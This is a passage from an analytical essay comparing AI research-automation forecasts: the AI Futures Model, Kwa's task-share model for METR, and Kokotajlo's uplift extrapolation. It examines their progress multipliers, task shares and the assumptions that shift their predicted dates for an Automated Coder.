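The August version also corrected a double count that could affect any takeoff model. The code had used today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve alone, then added AI's contribution on top. If AI already doubles the pace of software progress and software efficiency grows fivefold a year, people alone would achieve only about 2.2-fold growth, the square root of 5. Applying the multiplier of 2 to the observed fivefold growth would give 25-fold growth.

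### Why the forecast moved by up to five years

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* used a progress multiplier instead of this curve. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separated existing AI from the Superhuman Coder, then let AI speed up the remaining work. Jurkovic estimated that the multiplier would be 5.5 when the Superhuman Coder arrived, and Lifland estimated 8.5, with an 80 percent range from 2.5 to 40. They applied the multiplier to software, which they took to be half of all progress, and let it grow by equal percentages between the present and the milestone.

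If the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at Lifland's 8.5, the equal-percentage rule makes it 3.1 halfway through the gap. If 1/m fell evenly instead, the multiplier would be just under 2 at that point. As a critic of the model noticed, running the rule backwards also gives the odd result that AI used to slow research down. With these values, the multiplier falls below 1 when the rule is extended back from the starting date by only 5 percent of the gap. By contrast, Jurkovic had guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made software progress 3 to 30 percent faster.

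With every input at its median, the older model predicted the Superhuman Coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, or in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. In the equivalent run from December 2025, the AI Futures Model predicted December 2031. Its developers break down the nearly five-year change from January 2027 as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
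| Diminishing returns to research, and less speedup from AI before the Superhuman Coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as a research input | 1 year |

The first row shows the same effect in a real forecast that the toy case shows with invented numbers. Half of the older model's extra early uplift came from a bug in how it filled in multipliers between the present and the Superhuman Coder, and the other half came from the choice of an optimistic path. New evidence about AI explains little of the delay, since only about 0.6 years of it came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old values had predicted.

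Lifland had already found part of the problem in May 2025. He and Jurkovic had built two versions of the timelines model, one that extrapolated time horizons and one that started from a research benchmark and added up the remaining gaps. Treating diminishing returns more carefully delayed the median by 13 months in the first version and 8 months in the second.

Comparisons between forecasts also go wrong when they mix different summary statistics. For the original time-horizon version, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the most likely year (2026), the median of many simulations (August 2027) and the result of one run with median inputs (January 2027). Several newspapers compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a median or a median-input run from the new one, which made the change look larger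 than it was.

The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. In its simulations, there is a 38 percent chance of getting from the Superhuman Coder to superintelligence as fast as the median in *AI 2027*, about a year. With Lifland's inputs, the median simulation in December 2025 took about five years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. But Lifland himself expected about two years and Kokotajlo one and a half, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing hardware.

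These forecasts have since moved back toward earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly again. It also clarified that they assume progress as fast as technology allows, so a pause or new regulation would make the actual dates later.

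### Kwa's model with either input

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them worried Kwa in particular. Changing how quickly time horizons speed up could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His simpler model for METR avoids time horizons and fits in two equations:

S′ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f/(1−f) = (C·S/E)^v

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI does half of all research tasks. The second equation is another way of writing Kwa's S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of automated to remaining work grows as a power of effective compute.

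| Input | Kwa's range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25 to 50% | 37.5% |
| 1/v, how slowly automation responds to capability | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.85 |
| Labor's part of the exponents, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | 0.235 |
| Sum of the exponents, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | 0.65 |
| Growth of software efficiency, January 2026 | Fivefold a year | – |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year | – |
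| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 | – |

With the midpoints, the ratio of automated to remaining work is 0.6 at the start. At 99 percent automation it is 99, or 165 times as high. Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years. Growth slows in the model, so a hand calculation gives about seven years, or early 2033. Kwa's summary gives late 2032 as the median of his simulations, but his list of results gives mid-2032.

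Kwa's assumption that time horizons don't speed up by themselves is deliberately conservative, as are his rules against full automation and substitution between tasks. By contrast, the Cobb-Douglas function for labor and compute makes progress slightly faster than in the AI Futures Model.

Kwa's equations also allow a direct comparison of the two inputs if we replace the term for automated labor with a progress multiplier and keep human staff, compute and everything else the same. In the next table, the multiplier grows by a fixed percentage each time effective compute rises by a fixed factor, and reaches its final value when AI can do 99 percent of tasks. These are hand calculations with the midpoints, not runs of his code.

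| What AI contributes to research | Progress multiplier at 99% | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No more than in January 2026 | 1.1 | Late 2033 |
| Labor saved by a growing task share, as in Kwa's model | 2.6 | Early 2033 |
| Multiplier rising to 5 | 5 | Mid-2032 |
| Multiplier rising to 25 | 25 | Early 2031 |

Freezing AI's help at its January 2026 level delays 99 percent automation by only about nine months. Most of the progress in this version of the model comes from more chips, more people and software that was already improving quickly. The 2032 date therefore rests mainly on a forecast that AI will keep improving, combined with a guess about how improvement turns into automation, so it is poor evidence that AI will greatly speed up its own development.

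The small gap between the first two rows also helps explain why labor's part of the exponents has little effect on Kwa's dates. Kwa attributes the small effect to rapid growth in both labor and compute. The dates depend most on how quickly research gets harder and how slowly automation responds to capability. A β of 0.9 still gives a median of 2034. Changing the response alone moves the median past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. At 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise automation from 50 to 73 percent.

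Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from this model when he says that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. All his simulations use the same S-shaped curve, so they can't show what would happen if the last tenth of research were much harder to automate than the first half. He thinks testing the model on earlier years is probably impossible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. In a later discussion, he agreed that his own view was less certain than the model's output.

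### Extrapolating coding uplift

The August 2026 update to the AI Futures Model includes a forecast based on only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 measures the gain from AI, which would be zero if AI made no difference.

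The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, or May 2028 counting from August 2026. The full model puts the uplift at the Automated Coder at 32, and using that figure instead adds less than four months.

The doubling time is the hardest of the three numbers to justify. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the multiplier rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that growth is slower.

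He argues that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. This holds only if staff overstate their gain by a constant factor. For example, if they always report three times their real gain, the true gains were 0.08 and 1, and the doubling time is unchanged. But if they overstate their speed by a constant factor, a small reported gain can actually be a slowdown. Developers in METR's first trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the September survey's 1.25x by 1.5 gives 0.83x, which would mean that AI slowed people down, and a negative gain has no doubling time.

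The extrapolation, run backwards, gives an uplift of 1.19x for August 2025, when METR began its second trial, which found speedups of 1.04x to 1.22x. It gives 1.22x for September 2025, close to the 1.25x in Anthropic's survey, but only 1.6x for April 2026, far below the 4x that Anthropic's staff had just reported. Kokotajlo therefore relies on the surveys for the growth rate but doesn't accept their latest uplift figure.

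### The same curve in two forms

Under Amdahl's law the labor multiplier is 1/(1−f), and subtracting 1 leaves f/(1−f), which is the left side of Kwa's second equation. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, his S-shaped curve for the task share therefore implies that the multiplier minus 1 grows exponentially. With no substitution, the two methods give the same forecast in different units.

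This lets us compare their numbers directly. At 13-fold growth a year, a doubling time of five months corresponds to a 1/v of about 1.5, the fastest automation that Kwa's range allows. His midpoint of 2.85 corresponds to a doubling time of about nine months, and his slowest value to nearly 14 months. The next table gives the number of months needed to reach an uplift of 20.

| Uplift today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 9 months |
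|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 59 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 38 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 24 |

Kokotajlo's numbers and Kwa's midpoint give dates nearly a year and a half apart, even when both start from 2x. Part of the difference could be real, because Kokotajlo's figures refer to coding and Kwa's to all AI research, and coding may well be easier to automate than the rest. But a modeler who accepts both estimates must also believe that coding is speeding up about twice as fast as AI research as a whole.

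The comparison works only if uplift means parallel labor, and the August update doesn't make clear whether it does. The full model calculates total coding labor before taking the square root, and its developers described the earlier 1.8x figure as having more engineers, which is a parallel gain. But the August update calls uplift a speedup and supports its 2x figure with trials that timed individual developers, which measure something closer to a serial gain. A modeler who treats the figures as serial has to square them before converting them to task shares, because the parallel exponent is 0.5.

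| Meaning of the figure | Uplift | Equivalent parallel labor | Share of coding tasks, no substitution | Share of coding tasks, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, today | 2x | 2 | 50% | 37% |
| Parallel, at the Automated Coder | 20x | 20 | 95% | 86% |
| Serial, today | 2x | 4 | 75% | 60% |
| Serial, at the Automated Coder | 20x | 400 | 99.75% | 98% |

The parallel reading fits better with Kwa's guess of 25 to 50 percent for all research tasks, since it implies that AI does 37 to 50 percent of coding. It also means that the Automated Coder speeds up software progress less. Under the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa uses for researchers who spent half their time coding, coding 20 times as fast makes them 4.5 times as productive. With the exponent of 0.55, software progress is then 2.3 times as fast. If the 20x is parallel, researchers are only 2.1 times as productive and software progress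 is 1.5 times as fast.

Both figures are far below 5, the multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the somewhat stronger Superhuman Coder. Their multiplier includes gains from using compute better. Even if the 20x is serial, researchers' 4.5-fold gain would fall just short of the speedup of about 5 that Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks is needed to double overall AI progress.

METR's later assessment of Anthropic fits poorly with an uplift of 2x. If AI helped only with coding, reaching the M of about 2 from the last section would take a serial coding speedup of roughly 12x, and the extrapolation would then reach 20x in less than four months. AI more likely helps with other research work too, and then coding uplift alone doesn't predict the pace of AI progress well. Changing only the 2x or only the definition of uplift can move the forecast by more than a year, so a modeler who uses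 this method should update them together.

### Does a large uplift mean full automation?

A reader of the August update asked why any speedup, however large, should make a company willing to dismiss all its programmers. This is a gap in the method. Suppose AI does 95 percent of coding tasks instantly and can't do the other 5 percent at all. If tasks can't substitute for one another, engineers who use the AI produce 20 times as much, but the AI alone produces no working software. The company would give up the AI rather than the engineers, so this AI isn't an Automated Coder despite its uplift of 20.

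The full model avoids this by requiring AI to be able to do every coding task, and the simulation then produces an uplift of 32. The three-number version assumes that AI will become able to do the last tasks at about the time uplift reaches 20. That could happen, but the uplift trend doesn't show that it will. Evidence that AI can complete coding projects without human help would be more useful here than another survey of how fast people work.

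Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gives almost the same date for the Automated Coder. He also compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, it would arrive in early 2028.

This agreement deserves limited weight. The same few people chose the inputs for all three extrapolations, including the revenue at which coding would be fully automated and the required time horizon. The AI Futures Project also discloses that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. In the comparison with *AI 2027*, progress in uplift was much slower relative to the scenario than progress on most other measures, partly because the developers had lowered their estimate of its starting value. Uplift matters most for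 takeoff, so a forecast based on the average pace of 75 percent may put the speedup of AI research too early.

### What to ask of each input

Before comparing two forecasts or moving a number from one model to another, a modeler needs answers to the questions in this table. A forecast that gives only a task share leaves the questions in the left column unanswered, and one that gives only a multiplier leaves those in the right column unanswered.

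| Task share | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| **Task list:** Which tasks count, and does the list include work that people do only because AI made it cheap? | **Counterfactual:** Is the comparison with no AI, 2024 AI or today's AI, and with how many human researchers? |
| **Weights:** Does each task count by number, hours before AI, hours now, or pay? | **Compute limits:** Does the figure describe research labor, or progress with a fixed supply of chips? |
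| **Substitution:** Can more work on automated tasks make up for too little work on the others? | **Path shape:** How does the multiplier rise between today's value and the final one? |
| **Quality:** Does AI merely match people on its tasks or outperform them, and how much checking does it need? | **Diminishing returns:** Does the human-only time assume constant or growing research input, and does it allow for ideas getting harder to find? |
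| **Adoption lag:** Is this the share AI could do or the share it does, and how long does a company take to get from one to the other? | **Adoption:** Does the figure assume that the company already uses AI wherever it helps? |
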